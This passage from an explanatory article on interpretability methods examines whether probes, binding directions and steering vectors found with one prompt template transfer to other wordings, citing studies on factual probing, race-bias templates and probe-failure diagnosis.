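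The stories vary in wording and layout, but every one still has two people, the same kinds of attribute and the same lists of possible values. In a prompt with three people, the binding measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third. How researchers find a direction can also affect what transfers. Feng and colleagues compared their method with one that searches for directions by training on swaps between two people. In prompts with three people, the directions from that search could swap the first two but not the second and third, while the directions from their own method could swap both pairs.

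### The same facts in natural text

Tests of factual knowledge provide contrary evidence. Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models from the BERT era in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*. "Probing" here means asking the model to fill in a missing word, with no classifier on its activations. Two of the datasets contain the same facts in templates and in template-free text. For example, the model must fill in the birth year in the template "Tan Jiexi (born ___)", while the matching Wikipedia sentence also gives a birthday, a birthplace and a profession.

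The models did better on natural sentences than on templates. Average accuracy was 21 percent with natural text and 11 percent with templates on the first dataset, and 9.4 and 2.5 percent on the second. BERT-large scored 72 percent on the natural version of the first dataset and 30 percent on the templated version. The best general models mostly kept their ranks, but the ranks of other models changed. RoBERTa-large ranked 7th on natural text and 12th on templates in the first dataset, while RoBERTa-base ranked 12th on natural text and 7th on templates in the second. Models also tended to give the same answer for many different subjects when tested with templates.

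Natural text can raise scores without being a better measure of a model's knowledge. The extra words can reveal the answer, and BERT and RoBERTa were trained on Wikipedia, so the same sentences may have been in their training data. Shaier and colleagues also built a biomedical dataset from abstracts published after the models' training, which rules out memorised sentences, but it has no templated version of the same facts. Some changes in rank may also be noise, since the 16 models average 2.5 percent accuracy and small differences can reorder them.

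The results undermine rankings that rely on one template. A probing study that ranks layers or models can have the same problem, because its template may suit some layers or models better than others. Testing the ranking on several templates and on natural sentences would show whether it is stable, even if neither kind of text is a perfect measure.

### Flaws that all the templates share

More templates reduce only the errors that differ between templates. If every template pushes the result in the same direction by an amount $c$, the average squared error is

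$$c^2 + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Tn}$$

and the first term stays the same however many templates the researcher adds. Held-out templates don't expose the problem either, because they have the same flaw.

*Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) may provide an example. Its "probes" are test sentences that models classify as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers change only the race each sentence mentions. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), describes three sets of templates: sentences about culture and heritage, definitions of occupations, and statements about a person's standing or conduct.

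With the first set, most models misclassified positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentences mentioned White people than on average across racial groups. The pattern was weaker in the other two sets and didn't appear in every model. But with the occupation sentences, all the models were less likely to classify neutral text as positive when it mentioned White people. The results were similar whether Kohankhaki and colleagues trained the models to classify sentiment or just asked them to.

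They doubt that this reflects a real bias against White people. English writers often mention race when someone isn't White and omit it when someone is, so "Black president" is more common than "White president". Linguists call this asymmetry markedness. All three template sets state the person's race, which may make the sentences about White people unusual text for a model and so distort its answers. If so, adding a fourth set that also states race would only make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

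Markedness remains a hypothesis because the study included no templates without the asymmetry. It also can't easily explain why sentences about African Americans often showed a similar pattern, since writers do tend to mention race in that case. A better test would convey race in other ways or use real texts for which the group is known from separate records. *Compared to What?* (2026) notes that benchmarks of this type assume any difference in the output comes from the changed attribute, and proposes baselines to check this assumption.

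A researcher can look for flaws shared across a probing study's templates by listing what they all have in common. Eight rewordings of "Alice is tall" may all name the trait outright, describe one person at a time and put the name before the trait. The researcher can then write a template that lacks one of these features.

### When a probe fails on a new template

Accuracy alone can't show whether a low score on a new template means that the probe's threshold is in the wrong place, that the model encodes the property differently there, or that the two templates have no relevant structure in common.

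The threshold is the easiest to check. Suppose the new wording moves every activation by the same vector $\delta$. A probe with direction $w$ and constant $b$ then gives the score

$$w \cdot (h + \delta) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot \delta$$

so every score changes by the same amount. The probe may then label everything negative, but its AUROC stays the same because the ranking hasn't changed. The AUROC has to come from the new template alone, because pooling the two templates would mix shifted scores with unshifted ones.

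The researcher can correct such a shift by subtracting each template's average activation before applying the probe. This needs no labels, but it works only if both templates have the same mix of positive and negative examples. A shift might explain some of the Spanish results, because Feng and colleagues' food probe reports no food when all its scores are below a threshold. It could therefore miss a food that still has the highest score. Ranking the foods by score without the threshold would show how often this happens.

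If the AUROC falls as well, the researcher needs to train more probes:

| Old probe's AUROC on the new template | New probe trained on the new template | Probe trained on both, tested on a third | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Not needed | Not needed | Shifted threshold |
| Near 0.5 | Succeeds | Succeeds | A common direction that the old probe missed |
| Near 0.5 | Succeeds | Fails | Different encodings, or a separate cue in each template |
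| Near 0.5 | Fails | Fails | No linear structure found in the new template |

The third template matters because a new probe can succeed by learning a cue specific to the new template. If the old probe fails because it relies mostly on gaze, for example, the model may still encode lying the same way in both templates. Training a probe on both makes gaze less useful, and if that probe works on a third template, the first two probably share a direction for lying. An AUROC well below 0.5 points to a reversed ranking, as in Jayabahu's game, rather than missing information.

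The conclusion in the last row of the table, that the property is absent, is the hardest to establish. Before drawing it, the researcher should try other layers and token positions, use enough training examples, and check that the model can answer questions about the property in the new template. Even then, a linear probe could miss a property that the model encodes nonlinearly.

These checks help interpret two failures in Shu's results. Shu subtracted the average activation of each group of matched prompts before testing the same-or-different direction on different words for one category. This removes any shift common to the group, so a misplaced threshold can't by itself explain the accuracies of 50 to 64 percent.

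The other failure occurred in GPT-2, where a readout trained on an old layout had an average penalty 1.26 higher on a new layout than a readout adapted to it. The information was still available in the new layout. Because the penalty depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, this comparison can't show whether the direction had changed or only the scale and threshold.

Steering can also fail to transfer because a vector that carries the same information in two templates can still push the answer in opposite directions. Shu added the same vector at the same strength to Qwen2.5-1.5B in two sets of prompts that differed in wording and colour answers. It slightly increased the model's preference for the queried person's colour in one set and slightly reduced it in the other. In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect was positive in both sets. Researchers who reuse a steering vector therefore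 have to check the sign of its effect in each new template.
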